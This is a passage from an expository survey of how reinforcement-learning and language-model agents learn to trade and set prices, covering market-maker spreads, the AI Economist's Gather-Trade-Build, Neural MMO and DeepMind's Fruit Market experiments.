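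This last step also requires V to have a continuous, positive density and a′(m) + b′(m) to be at most 2 for every m, where a′ and b′ are the rates at which the zero-profit quotes change with m. This means that if the mid-price rises by a cent, the midpoint of the zero-profit quotes may rise by at most a cent. The uniform distribution satisfies this condition because each quote rises by half a cent, so the sum is 1. The distribution with a peak at $0.50 violates it because the midpoint of the zero-profit quotes jumps from about 42 to about 58 cents as m crosses the peak.

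Onger and Foscari also simulated two learners using a version of Exp3 that removes internal regret. Exp3 is a standard algorithm for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. V followed a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100,000 rounds, the average quotes were closer to the competitive ones on finer grids, though not every refinement brought them closer. In a second test, with prices 10 cents apart, the spread rose almost in proportion to the standard deviation of V but was still above the theoretical spread after 1.5 million rounds. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the competitive spread is about 16 cents, which a 10-cent grid can't match exactly.

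The theorem is about average prices over a long time. It doesn't establish how long learning takes, and it allows occasional quotes far from any equilibrium. It also doesn't cover the usual reinforcement-learning methods, since Q-learning and policy-gradient methods don't in general guarantee low internal regret.

### Wide spreads without collusion

Onger and Foscari also prove that the equilibrium spread is proportional to the standard deviation of V, as long as the distribution keeps its shape. If V is uniform on [0.25, 0.75] instead of [0, 1], its standard deviation halves, the quotes become $0.375 and $0.625, and the spread falls from 50 to 25 cents. The trader knows V exactly in both cases, so the number of informed traders doesn't explain the difference.

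They contrast this with Glosten and Milgrom's model, where a larger share of insiders widens the spread. But higher volatility also widens the spread in that model. In the example of the $1 or $11 stock, doubling the gap between the two values doubles the spread, even though the share of insiders stays the same.

When a good becomes more volatile, all its market makers should widen their spreads at the same time, even without coordinating. A test for collusion that uses only prices could wrongly flag this as a cartel. Onger and Foscari recommend controlling for volatility, but note that this is difficult when volatility has to be estimated.

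Glosten and Milgrom's work suggests another check, at least for a good whose value lasts from one trade to the next. If the spread comes only from adverse selection, each trade changes the market maker's estimate of that value, and the next price equals the last one on average. If the spread also covers costs or monopoly profits, prices tend to bounce between the bid and the ask. A strong bounce is therefore a reason to look further, but it could come from ordinary costs rather than collusion.

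### When both sides own the stock

In Onger and Foscari's game, whatever the market makers gain, the trader loses. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which the two sides can gain together. A single maker represents everyone who provides liquidity, and a single taker represents everyone who places orders. Each agent holds cash and stock and tries to maximise the value of its holdings at the market price.

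In each round, the maker sets how strongly trades move the price, and the taker chooses how much to buy or sell. They trade at the resulting price, and then a random shock that averages one multiplies that price. Because the trade takes place at the expected next price, the maker expects no profit from the trade itself. Foscari and colleagues use this pricing rule to represent competition among many market makers.

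Suppose the stock is at $100, the taker owns 60 shares and the maker owns 40. The taker buys 10 shares from the maker, which pushes the price up 10 percent, so the taker pays $110 for each. Leaving the shock aside, the taker now has 70 shares worth $7,700 and has spent $1,100, so it is $600 richer. The maker has 30 shares worth $3,300 and has received $1,100, so it is $400 richer. Together they have gained $1,000, although they still own the same 100 shares and the same total cash.

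Foscari and colleagues split these incentives into a competitive part and a shared part. In the example, the competitive part is worth +$100 to the taker and −$100 to the maker, because the taker owns more shares. The shared part is worth $500 to each. As long as both own some stock, both gain from any expected rise in the price, so their best choices are the same as if they were working together.

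To measure overpricing, Foscari and colleagues compare the market price with a fundamental price that experiences the same shocks but no effect from trades. If the taker buys with probability φ, a purchase raises the price by a fraction x, and a sale lowers it by a fraction y, the average change per round in the logarithm of the ratio between the two prices is

μ = φ log(1 + x) + (1 − φ) log(1 − y).

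With equal odds of buying and selling, a rise of 10 percent and a fall of 5 percent, this is

μ = 0.5 × 0.0953 − 0.5 × 0.0513 ≈ 0.022.

After 100 such rounds, the market price is typically about nine times the fundamental price. Whenever μ is positive, this ratio eventually grows without limit. If both price moves were 10 percent, μ would be about −0.005 and the stock would become underpriced, because a 10 percent fall more than cancels a 10 percent rise.

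Foscari and colleagues prove that learners reach overpricing in finite time if they make steady progress toward it. While μ is below some positive target, each update must raise μ by at least a fixed amount on average, and the random variation around that average must not be too extreme. They apply this result to gradient ascent, in which each agent adjusts its settings in the direction that raises its expected wealth, within the limits of the available cash and stock. But their proof for this case assumes that updates would make progress without noise and that noise doesn't cancel that progress. They don't derive either assumption from the market.

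The evidence that learners move toward overpricing comes from simulations, in which gradient ascent did so from every starting point shown. Purchases shrank but came to move the price strongly, while sales stopped moving it. Agents that care about long-run growth in wealth have the same incentive as those that look only one round ahead.

Foscari and colleagues describe their model as a proof of concept that leaves out forces working against rising prices, and they don't predict that real prices will rise forever.

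### Why the two results differ

The two results are compatible because one is about the spread and the other is about the price level. The biggest difference between the models is how the agents value the good. Onger and Foscari's market makers earn a − V when they sell and V − b when they buy, and no quote can change V. In the other model, agents measure their wealth at a price that their own trades move. If the stock eventually paid out its fundamental value and the agents were rewarded only then, trading couldn't increase their combined wealth, so they would no longer share a reason to push the price up.

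Foscari and colleagues similarly expect learning agents to produce no mispricing in prediction markets. Every contract one trader owns there is another trader's liability, so a price rise only moves wealth from one side to the other. This is an extrapolation, because their model doesn't allow the negative holdings such a market needs, but it would be a good test of their explanation.

The models also treat competition differently. Onger and Foscari's market makers can take orders from each other by undercutting. Foscari and colleagues model only one maker. Their pricing rule removes its trading profit, but there is no rival to offer customers a smaller price impact. It is still unknown whether overpricing would survive if several makers learned separately.

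Neither model includes agents averse to inventory risk, differences in speed, or a book in which unfilled orders carry over from one round to the next. Neither lets agents respond to a rival's earlier quotes, so market makers can't sustain tacit collusion by punishing undercutting, as they do in the simulations that later sections discuss. Both models also take trade as given. Onger and Foscari's trader has to buy or sell in every round, and Foscari and colleagues fix the odds of buying and selling in advance, whereas agents that start with no knowledge must first discover that trading is profitable.

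## A simulated economy with a shared order book: Gather-Trade-Build

Gather-Trade-Build is a simulated economy in which agents can earn money without trading, so an experiment can test whether they trade at all. Researchers at Salesforce created it for the AI Economist, a project that uses reinforcement learning to design tax policies. The agents collect wood and stone and earn coins by building houses with them. An agent can do this alone, but it can also buy and sell materials through an order book. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced the economy with four agents in *The AI Economist* (2020) and published a revised version with four or ten agents in *The AI Economist* (2022).

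### Why an agent would trade

The four agents live on a grid of 25 by 25 cells for 1,000 time steps. An agent collects wood or stone by moving onto a cell that holds some, and the cell then stays empty until new material appears at random. Building a house uses one unit of each and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's fixed building skill. In the first version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Zheng and colleagues treat these coins as payment from a wider economy that they don't simulate, so the payment doesn't fall as more houses go up.

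An agent that has C coins and has done a total of L units of labour has utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23,

and its reward at each step is the change in u. Each extra coin is therefore worth less to an agent that already has many. Moving and gathering cost 0.21 units of labour each, posting an order costs 0.05, and building a house costs 2.1.

Suppose two agents each have 300 coins, one unit of wood and one of stone. At that level of wealth, the labour of building a house offsets about 7.8 coins of income. The more skilled agent receives 22.2 coins for a house and so gains 14.4 overall, while the less skilled agent receives 11.3 and gains only 3.5. Ignoring the small amount of labour needed to post orders, the less skilled agent should sell its materials for any total above 3.5 coins, and the more skilled agent should buy another set for any total below about 14.4.

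These are reservation prices, like the ones on Smith's cards, but here they follow from each agent's skill and wealth, so they change as the agent gets richer. When an agent has 1,000 coins, the labour is worth 10.3 coins, and the less skilled agent gains only one coin by building.

### One order from posting to execution

Wood and stone each have a continuous double auction that agents can use from anywhere on the map. Every order is for one unit at a whole number of coins from 0 to 10. With eleven prices, two goods and a choice of buying or selling, an agent has 44 trading actions. Its other six actions are moving in each of four directions, building, and doing nothing.

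In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one agent asks 3 coins for a stone and another then asks 7. Each seller can place its order only if it has a stone and no more than five open orders for stone. An order stays in the book for 50 steps unless someone matches it first. Every agent can see the number of bids and asks at each price, the average price of past trades, and the number of past trades at each price.

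A third agent, with at least 8 coins, now bids 8. The exchange matches this bid with the lower ask, and the trade takes place at 3 coins because the ask came first. The buyer receives the stone at once, however far away the seller is. The ask at 7 coins stays in the book. If the bid had come first, the buyer would have paid the seller 8 coins instead of 3.

### Who gathers and who builds

In an example episode without taxes from the first version, the least skilled agent collected only wood and the next least skilled only stone, and both sold what they found. The most skilled agent did almost nothing but build, using materials it bought from the others. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling. Zheng and colleagues describe this division of labour as typical of their trained agents. It appeared again in the revised version, where the most skilled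 agent also worked the most and had the highest income and utility.

The designers didn't assign these roles, but the map may have encouraged them. In the revised four-agent version, the least skilled agent starts in an area with wood, the second in one with stone, the third in one with both, and the most skilled in one with neither. An agent that starts beside the wood might specialise in wood whatever its skill. The first version is better evidence that skill matters, because it assigned skills and starting places at random. Even so, Zheng and colleagues attribute the specialisation in that version to both skill and starting place.

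Every agent starts with no coins, so the most skilled agent can't buy materials right away. Unless taxes redistribute coins, it has to gather the materials for its first house before it can buy more from other agents.

It is hard to judge how well these agents trade because there is no human benchmark. Zheng and colleagues ran tax experiments with people, but disabled trading because none of the several interfaces they tried was usable enough. The people often blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the trained agents did not do, and the researchers think the lack of trading partly explains this. The baselines in both versions are other tax systems, not other kinds of trader. Constrained random traders with the same skills would have been a useful baseline, since they might also have moved much of the wood and stone to the agents who could use it best.

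### A tax that lowered other agents' incomes

Each episode has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the end of each year, the simulation taxes every agent's income and divides the revenue equally among them. Zheng and colleagues found that a tax could hurt agents who didn't pay it. Only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the second-highest of the seven tax brackets, which covered yearly income between 204 and 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket went up, the two least skilled agents earned less. The most skilled agent bought fewer materials, so the average price and the number of trades both fell, and the agents selling materials lost income.

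The earlier example shows why a builder would cut back. Taxable income is the change in an agent's coins over the year, so money spent on materials reduces it. Suppose the builder with 300 coins keeps only half of each extra coin after tax. It then has to make a profit of 15.6 coins before tax to make up for 7.8 coins' worth of labour. Ignoring the share of its tax that it gets back, the most it will pay for a set of wood and stone falls from 14.4 coins to 6.6, so it would no longer buy a set priced at 10 coins.

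Taxes can also partly undo specialisation. One tax system in the experiments uses a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the first version, the least skilled agents collected fewer materials under this system than under the tax policy that a neural network learned, and the most skilled agent collected more for itself.

Saez's formula depends on elasticity, the percentage by which income falls when the share people keep after tax falls by 1 percent. Zheng and colleagues used a standard statistical method to estimate an elasticity of about 0.87 in their economy, but the formula produced the best outcomes when they set it to about 3. They attribute much of this gap to trade, because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. Trade volume was highest under the learned tax policy, where the least skilled agents earned 9 percent more from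 trading than under the baselines.

These results come from a very small economy. Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are "not meant to be applied in the real world". The simulation leaves out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face, and its agents' behaviour isn't calibrated to real-world data.

### What the designers built in

The simulation gives the agents money and a market, so trade would be common even before any learning. If an untrained agent has 10 coins and some of each material, and chooses among its 50 actions at random, it posts an order 88 percent of the time until it reaches its limit on open orders. If the prices are random too, a bid is at least as high as an ask in 66 of the 121 possible combinations, or 55 percent. The agents have to learn which trades are worth making, which is much easier than discovering trade itself.

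The agents also shared parameters, so they didn't each have to discover useful behaviour for themselves. They specialised in the sense that a single network learned to gather when an agent's building skill was low and to build when it was high. This doesn't establish that independent learners would find complementary roles.

The training schedule also helped. Labour costs reduce an untrained agent's reward at every step, and it rarely earns anything, so it could learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced labour costs and then taxes, and rewarded agents for keeping some randomness in their behaviour. The experiments don't show whether the same trade would appear if agents faced the full costs from the start.

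Some of the economy's resemblance to real ones was also deliberate. The researchers chose skills and labour costs so that trained agents would have roughly the income distribution of the United States in 2018, so a match with that distribution isn't a discovery. The fall in material prices when the builder bought less is more interesting, because nobody programmed it. Supply and demand would predict this fall, but the researchers didn't calculate a competitive equilibrium to compare the prices with.

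All agents use the same order books and delivery is free, so none can profit by carrying wood from where it is cheap to where it is expensive. Johanson and colleagues built Fruit Market, an economy with neither money nor a global order book.

### Item markets in simulated games

Neural MMO is an open-source research platform modelled on massively multiplayer online games. *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, by Suarez and Isola, added eight professions and a global market. Each profession produces items that others need, so no agent can supply itself with everything. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) report that the market has 161 types of item. A seller lists an item at a price in gold, and a buyer can only accept or decline that price.

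Buyers therefore can't post bids, so the order book contains only sell offers. When Smith let only sellers call out prices, his students ended up trading below the equilibrium price. Learning agents in Neural MMO might do the same, but Suarez and Isola offer their system as a tool for future research. They supply scripted agents for each profession and hope others will use it to study how learning agents come to specialise.

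Later work on the platform has kept the market without focusing on trade. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) describes worlds with 128 agents that fight, practise professions and trade. In a competition that year, entrants trained agents to complete tasks such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating another agent. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the number of completed tasks decided the ranking. An agent could complete many of these tasks without buying or selling anything, so a high rank isn't evidence of good trading.

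*Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) reports that language-model agents in a game economy also specialised in different roles, and that the economy followed basic market rules. The agents could negotiate trades with each other in words as well as use an auction. This is weaker evidence that such behaviour can arise from reward alone, because language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about buying and selling.

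### Trading houses and skills

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) compared reinforcement learning with language models in two similar economies. The first was an extended version of Gather-Trade-Build with six agents and iron as a third material. Three experts could build from the start, while three novices first had to buy building skill from the experts. Novices could also buy finished houses. The second economy used Concordia, a framework in which language-model agents describe their actions in words and another model, called the game master, decides what happens.

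Dizaji varied who decided how to spend tax revenue on replenishing the three materials. The agents decided individually or by vote, or a central planner decided for them. The reinforcement learners built the most, relative to trading houses or skill, when they voted. The language models, however, seemed to build the most houses and trade the most skill under the central planner when the game master aimed for equality. When it aimed for productivity, building and both kinds of trade seemed highest under individual decisions.

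The extended economy reveals little about how agents learn to trade, because its rules largely determine who buys, who sells and what each side earns. Among the reinforcement learners, experts always sell houses and skill, and novices always buy them. Both sides receive income from a trade, in amounts that depend on their skill, and neither side's labour increases. An agent can therefore profit from trading without finding a good price.

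The comparison between governing systems is also weak. Dizaji ran each setting only once and averaged pairs of similar runs for the reinforcement learners, so the differences between the systems could easily be due to chance. Training stopped after 5,000 steps, which Dizaji acknowledges is too few to guarantee that learning had converged, although rewards had levelled off in almost all the runs.

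## Trade and prices learned from scratch: the Fruit Market experiments

The agents in Gather-Trade-Build started with a currency, a map-wide order book and a shared neural network. Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind removed all three in their Fruit Market, where agents learn independently and can only swap apples for bananas with others nearby. Their study is the fullest so far of whether independent learners discover trade and what prices they reach.

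### Growing one fruit and preferring the other

The map is a grid with apple trees, banana trees and rings of water. Half of the players are apple farmers. On a ripe apple tree, an apple farmer always picks two apples in the next step, but on a ripe banana tree it has only a 5 percent chance per step of picking two bananas. It receives a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. A tree takes 50 steps to bear fruit again. A player loses 0.25 reward for each tile it walks and 1 for each step in water. If it hasn't eaten for 30 steps, it also loses 1 per step until it eats.

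Each experiment trains a new population of eight apple farmers and eight banana farmers. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and has ten players, five drawn at random from each role. Training stops after an average of 800 million steps per agent, or about 800,000 episodes.

A player sees the part of the map in front of it, the fruit it is carrying, its hunger level, and the offers of players within four tiles. It can offer one to three of one fruit for one to three of the other, which makes 18 possible offers. An offer stays open while the player walks around, until the player trades, changes it or cancels it.

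The price of an apple is the number of bananas it trades for. An offer of three apples for one banana is an ask of 0.33, and an offer of three bananas for two apples is a bid of 1.5. The 18 offers allow only seven prices: 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

### How two offers become a trade

At the end of each step, the simulation goes through the players in random order and looks for a trading partner within four tiles of each. Two offers are compatible if each gives at least as much as the other asks for.

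Suppose an apple farmer offers two apples for one banana, and three banana farmers are in range. Their offers are:

- one banana for one apple
- two bananas for one apple
- one banana for three apples

The last offer isn't compatible because the apple farmer will give only two apples. The other two offers are compatible, but the simulation discards the offer of one banana because the other gives two for the same apple. It then checks whether another apple farmer nearby offers the remaining banana farmer a better deal. If several partners are still available, the nearest one gets the trade.

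The two players then trade the smallest quantities that satisfy both. The apple farmer asked for one banana and the banana farmer asked for one apple, so they swap one for one. Each keeps the extra fruit it was willing to give.

Johanson and colleagues liken this to a "spatially local order book" because it pairs nearby bids and asks, and players can see the offers around them before making their own. Unlike in an ordinary order book, the age of an offer affects neither its priority nor the price, and each player receives exactly what it asked for. A generous offer therefore puts a player ahead of its rivals, and the player gives up more only if its partner asks for more.

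### The first prices

When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents quickly learned to trade. Apple farmers picked mostly apples and ate mostly bananas, while banana farmers did the reverse. Agents with the same role learned at nearly the same pace, and the population settled at about 250 trades per episode.

During the first tenth of training, the most common trade changed from one apple for one banana to two for two, then to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three for three, which lasted. The matching rule helps explain how the agents could move away from two for two. An apple farmer that raised its offer to three apples for two bananas went ahead of its rivals, but still gave only two apples to a buyer that asked for two. Buyers could then discover that asking for three also worked, which lowered the price of an apple to 0.67 bananas. Three for three restored the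 equal price and moved three times as much fruit per trade as one for one.

Johanson and colleagues then trained another population with twice as many apple trees. It soon settled on three apples for two bananas, or about 0.66 bananas per apple, almost everywhere on the map. For a while, some banana farmers offered three bananas for three apples. They got priority but usually paid only two bananas, because that was all the apple farmers asked for. With twice as many banana trees instead, the price of an apple rose to about 1.5 bananas.

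Most of the benefit from the extra apple trees went to the banana farmers, who buy apples. They earned just under 2,000 reward per episode from eating apples, while apple farmers earned just over 1,000 from eating bananas. With equal numbers of trees, the two roles had earned about the same.

### Why the rewards did not fix the price

Both sides gain at every price the agents could choose. The table compares the reward each side would get from eating the fruit it gives away with the reward from eating the fruit it receives:

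| Trade | Apple farmer gives up | Apple farmer gains | Banana farmer gives up | Banana farmer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 apples for 1 banana | 3 | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 apple for 1 banana | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 apple for 3 bananas | 1 | 24 | 3 | 8 |

An apple farmer should accept anything above one eighth of a banana for an apple, and a banana farmer should give up to eight bananas for one. These reservation prices don't depend on the number of trees, so a population could have traded one for one in every experiment, leaving every agent much better off than without trade.

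Competition still favours a particular price. Because every available price is profitable, both sides want to sell everything they pick. Suppose the apple farmers have 300 apples to sell and the banana farmers have 200 bananas. All the fruit sells only if the 200 bananas trade for the 300 apples, at a price of about 0.67 bananas per apple. At a price of 1, 100 apples would go unsold, and their owners would have a reason to accept fewer bananas per apple. In general, the price that clears the market is the number of bananas for sale divided by the number of apples, so it should fall when apples become more plentiful.

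The fall in the agents' price is evidence only of the direction in which it moved, because Johanson and colleagues weren't trying to match a calculated equilibrium, and doubling the trees doesn't necessarily double the harvest. The matching rule also contributed to the fall by giving more generous offers priority. When the researchers allowed only offers that mirrored each other exactly, prices no longer changed reliably with scarcity.

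Random traders would make every offer equally often, since no offer causes a loss, and their prices would favour neither fruit unless a shortage stopped them from making the larger offers. The shift in price is therefore better evidence of learning than the number of trades.

### Tracing supply and demand

To test the effect of scarcity more widely, Johanson and colleagues varied the density of apple trees from one fifth to five times its usual level, then did the same for banana trees. They trained a separate population for each setting and compared the resulting prices and quantities, a method economists call comparative statics.

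Adding apple trees changes how many apples growers can supply at a given price without changing buyers' demand for them, so populations trained with different numbers of apple trees should all lie on the same demand curve. Adding banana trees changes how much buyers can offer for apples, so populations trained with different numbers of banana trees should trace the supply curve.

The demand curve sloped gently downward. An apple cost more than one banana when apple trees were rarer than banana trees, and less than one when apple trees were more common. The supply curve sloped upward, as theory predicts, but very steeply. When bananas were scarce, apples were cheap and growers picked fewer of them. When banana trees were three or five times as common as usual, apples were expensive, but growers picked only slightly more.

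The supply curve is less steep if it includes only the apples that growers sold. With a fifth as many banana trees as usual, growers sold almost no apples. With five times as many apple trees as usual, they ate about a third of their apples. A lower price therefore affected what growers did with their apples more than how many they picked.

Each point on these curves comes from a single training run. Discussing a similar set of runs, Johanson and colleagues say they wouldn't be surprised if a repeat ended one price step higher or lower. Only seven prices are possible, and 1 and 0.67 are just one step apart. The pattern across all the densities is therefore much stronger evidence than the result for doubled apple trees alone.

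### Where the agents did not respond

Johanson and colleagues attribute the steep supply curve to the small penalty for effort. At a price of 1, the two apples from one tree buy two bananas, worth 16 reward, which is enough to offset the penalty for walking 64 tiles. Even at the lowest price, 0.33, the two apples bring in 5.3 reward, enough to offset 21 tiles, or most of the way across the map. An apple farmer therefore has little reason to leave an apple on a tree at any price, apart from the time it takes to collect it and the water in the way.

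In another experiment, the researchers multiplied every agent's reward for eating an apple by between 0.2 and 5. The price of apples responded consistently, but production hardly changed. With the reward multiplied by five, an apple farmer received a reward of 5 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana, yet apple farmers ate many apples that they could have sold at a profit. If the population had moved to a price of three bananas per apple, an apple farmer would have earned 24 by selling an apple and eating the bananas, instead of 5 by eating the apple. A banana farmer would have given up bananas worth 3 to it for an apple worth 40.

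To remove the temptation for growers to eat their own apples, the researchers then changed the apple reward only for banana farmers. Cutting it to a half or a third of its usual value lowered the price but not production. Raising it changed neither. This surprised them, because they had expected banana farmers to compete for the more valuable apples, for example by offering two bananas instead of one.

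It isn't clear, though, that the price should have risen. Banana farmers already gained by spending all their bananas on apples when an apple was worth 8 to them, and raising that value to 40 didn't give them more bananas to spend. The market-clearing price would change only if they picked more bananas, and they may already have been picking nearly as many as they could because effort reduced their reward so little. The result may therefore reflect the environment more than a failure to learn. The earlier experiment is stronger evidence of such a failure, because the apple farmers passed up profitable sales.

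In the paper, Johanson and colleagues call the three sets of curves together a partial success. They are less reserved in a summary on DeepMind's website, where they describe the supply and demand curves as a replication of those in introductory economics courses. The graph in that summary comes from the tree-density experiment and includes only apples that growers sold, which gives the supply curve its gentler slope.

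### A trading partner with a fixed price

In the experiments so far, price and production both depended on what the agents learned. To separate them, Johanson and colleagues added a marketplace, a fixed square in the middle of the map that acts as a market maker with no spread and unlimited stock. At a price of 0.33, for example, it always offers one banana for three apples and three apples for one banana. Agents trade with it under the usual matching rule.

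The researchers trained a population at each of the seven possible marketplace prices, and each time the agents' average price matched the marketplace's exactly. If the marketplace pays three bananas for an apple, apple farmers have little reason to accept less from anyone else, so banana farmers have to pay three as well.

As the price rose, agents produced more apples and ate fewer. Production responded only weakly to price at 0.67 and above, so the researchers raised the penalty for walking from 0.25 to 1 per tile. Selling two apples at 0.33 now offset the penalty for walking only 5 tiles, compared with 48 tiles at a price of 3. Production then rose smoothly with the price. This supports the explanation that the original supply curve was steep because the walking penalty was too small.

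Without the marketplace, agents facing the higher penalty for walking hardly traded, and their few trades were at a price near 1, regardless of how common each fruit was. The marketplace made trade easier to learn because it was always in the same place, always had fruit and had an offer that never changed. Johanson and colleagues believe trade was so rare without it because both partners were still learning and had to explore together.

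When the agents produce fewer apples than they want to eat, the marketplace supplies the rest, so the price doesn't have to balance supply and demand as it does in a real market. These experiments are good evidence that agents respond sensibly to a given price, but they don't test whether agents can find the right price themselves.

The marketplace lost influence over prices when it became hard to reach. The researchers moved it outward in six steps, the last three into a barren area beyond the trees. While it was among the trees, all trades took place at its price. Once it was beyond them, the agents traded more with each other, and their prices moved back toward one banana per apple. When the marketplace was at its farthest point and paid three bananas per apple, some agents still carried apples there to sell, so apples sold for three bananas near the marketplace and one among the trees.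 On other maps, where apples and bananas grew in separate regions, price differences emerged without a marketplace, and some agents learned to profit from them as merchants.

The marketplace experiments also show why the number of trades is a poor measure of how much agents trade. When a central marketplace offered one-for-one swaps, agents made about 1,200 trades per episode, 900 of them with the marketplace. When the marketplace was far away, they made only about 250 trades but picked and ate roughly as many apples. Johanson and colleagues think this is probably because agents swapped three fruits at a time when trading with each other.

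### What followed

DeepMind released a version of Fruit Market in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of environments for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In two of its four Fruit Market tests, one farmer joins 11 players who have already settled on a price, and it should sell its fruit at that price. These tests demand more flexibility than the original experiments, in which agents traded only with others from their training population.

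Results from the released version may not be directly comparable with the original ones. That version penalizes crossing water by reducing stamina instead of reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* also describes a rule that offers must match exactly for a trade to occur, and the original agents' prices became unreliable under that kind of rule. *Fruit Market*, the documentation for a later adaptation, describes the original rule of compatible offers and smallest quantities, but lists 12 possible offers instead of 18.

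Garbus and Pollack found that scarcity doesn't always affect the price, even among agents that have learned to trade. Their four agents also learned independently, but instead of making offers, they traded by dropping food for each other to pick up. In one set of runs, patches of fruit held six units and patches of greens held four, and in another set the amounts were reversed. At first, agents gave away some of the more plentiful food for nothing. Later they swapped it at close to one for one, although they could have given three units of it for two of the other. Garbus and Pollack don't explain this. Competition may explain the difference from Fruit Market, because their agents mostly traded in fixed pairs, whereas a seller there can lose a customer to a more generous rival.

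Some later environments include trade without prices. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a miner, a forager and a warrior request materials from each other and give them away. Of the three learning methods tested, the one that produced the most trade also had the lowest final reward. All three players receive the same reward, so they have no reason to bargain, and the game can't show how self-interested agents would set a price.

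According to *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (2025), studies of reinforcement learning in order books also largely ignore distance, since it usually plays no role in the stock market. In Fruit Market, two prices can exist at the same time because of distance.

Another open question is how a trained population would react to a sudden change. Johanson and colleagues trained new agents for every setting, so their curves don't show what would happen if half the apple trees disappeared after trading had settled. They left this for future work. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) takes up a similar question in a simulated town where 100 language-model agents trade for 26 weeks. The simulation records every transaction so researchers can test whether prices and wages respond to shocks as they do in a real economy.

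## Which conditions trade needs in order to appear

Johanson and colleagues spent several years adjusting the Fruit Market game before its agents reliably learned to trade early in training. Their first version, in 2018, produced no trade. When they later undid some of their design choices one at a time, trade often became rare or disappeared.

### Why a first trade is so unlikely

Agents that have never traded can only learn that trade benefits them by completing a trade by accident. For this to happen, two agents must each hold something the other wants, be close enough to exchange it, and make offers that match. Johanson and colleagues call this joint exploration.

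Suppose each of two agents has spare fruit in one step out of ten. When it has fruit, it tries a suitable offer in one step out of fifty. The two agents are near each other in one step out of ten, and all these events are independent. If offers lapse at once, both agents must make theirs in the same step, which has a probability of

(1/10 × 1/50)² × 1/10 = 0.0000004,

or one accidental trade in 2.5 million steps.

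If each offer stays open for 20 steps, either agent can go first and the other has time to match it. That makes a trade about 40 times as likely, or roughly one trade every 64,000 steps. In Fruit Market, agents can also post offers while they are far apart and trade when they meet.

Learning can make trade less likely to emerge. Eating fruit brings a reward at once, so agents soon learn to eat whatever they pick. If each then has spare fruit in only one step out of a hundred, accidental trades become 100 times rarer. An agent with no fruit can still try an offer action, but nothing happens, so it learns nothing about trade.

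### Keeping something to sell

Removing the hunger penalty from Fruit Market made trade virtually disappear and total reward fall sharply, even though trained agents almost always eat within 30 steps and so avoid the penalty.

Johanson and colleagues considered two explanations for why trade depends on the hunger penalty. One is that agents without the penalty eat their fruit immediately and have nothing left to offer. These agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average. The other is that they harvest the fruit that gives them more reward when eaten, instead of the fruit they could sell. An apple farmer waits an average of 20 steps at a ripe banana tree, but then gets two bananas worth 16 reward, while two apples are worth only 2. Without the penalty, apple farmers picked mostly bananas.

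Hunger gives an apple farmer a reason to carry a few apples, because the farmer has about a one in five chance of waiting more than 30 steps for its bananas. An agent carrying apples can then discover that other agents will take them.

To separate the explanations, the researchers left out the hunger penalty but prevented farmers from picking the other role's fruit. Trade now appeared, but later than with hunger. For roughly the first 30 million steps, the agents ate almost everything they picked. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

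In the marketplace experiments, agents hardly traded when they lost 1 reward for each tile they walked. They still picked apples, but ate them. With no walking penalty, agents traded but picked almost the same number of apples at every price. The penalty therefore had to be high enough for prices to influence production but low enough for agents to find each other.

Trade also depended on the learning algorithm. The successful agents used V-MPO, a policy-gradient method published in 2019. Agents trained with A2C, an older method, did not trade, and their total reward was negative. An agent that does nothing for a whole episode scores −970, because hunger sets in after 30 of the 1,000 steps. Only eight of the sixteen A2C agents ever beat that score, and two of those eight still averaged well below zero.

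This is weak evidence about trade itself, because most of the A2C agents hadn't learned to feed themselves and so made poor trading partners. In earlier versions with smaller maps and fewer possible offers, A2C agents usually did trade, but they often stopped trading for hundreds of episodes, and they swapped fruit one for one regardless of how scarce either kind was.

### Changing how agents make offers

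Johanson and colleagues also tested rules that gave the agents less help. Under the normal matching rule, if an apple seller and a banana seller each pick one of their nine offers at random, their offers are compatible 44 percent of the time. When the researchers required offers to mirror each other exactly, that chance fell to 11 percent. They trained 14 populations under the stricter rule with different densities of trees, and four populations hardly traded.

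Exact matching also made it harder to change the price. A farmer that makes a more generous offer can't trade until a customer changes its offer to match, so both must explore together again for every new price. With equal numbers of trees, the population kept trading one for one instead of progressing to three for three.

Another version replaced the 18 ready-made offers with four actions that changed the agent's offer by adding or removing one apple or one banana, so offering three apples for three bananas took six actions. The agents learned to enter what they wanted before what they would give, which kept half-finished offers from executing at a bad price. But trade appeared in only four of 14 populations, always at a price of about one banana per apple. Even with equal numbers of trees, agents made half as many trades as usual and earned three quarters of the usual reward.

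When the researchers added actions for accepting the best nearby offer, the number of trades and the total reward both rose. But in all 14 populations, one role made all the offers and the other only accepted them, and the price shifted in favour of the role that made the offers. With equal numbers of trees, banana farmers earned almost 1,500 reward per episode and apple farmers just over 1,000, although neither role had a built-in advantage.

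Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting offers is easier to learn than making them, because an agent has only two accept actions but 18 possible offers. The agents that learned to accept settled on a strategy sooner, and the others then adjusted their offers to exploit them. Similarly, an agent in an ordinary order book that quickly learns to cross the spread might never find out that it could do better by posting its own orders.

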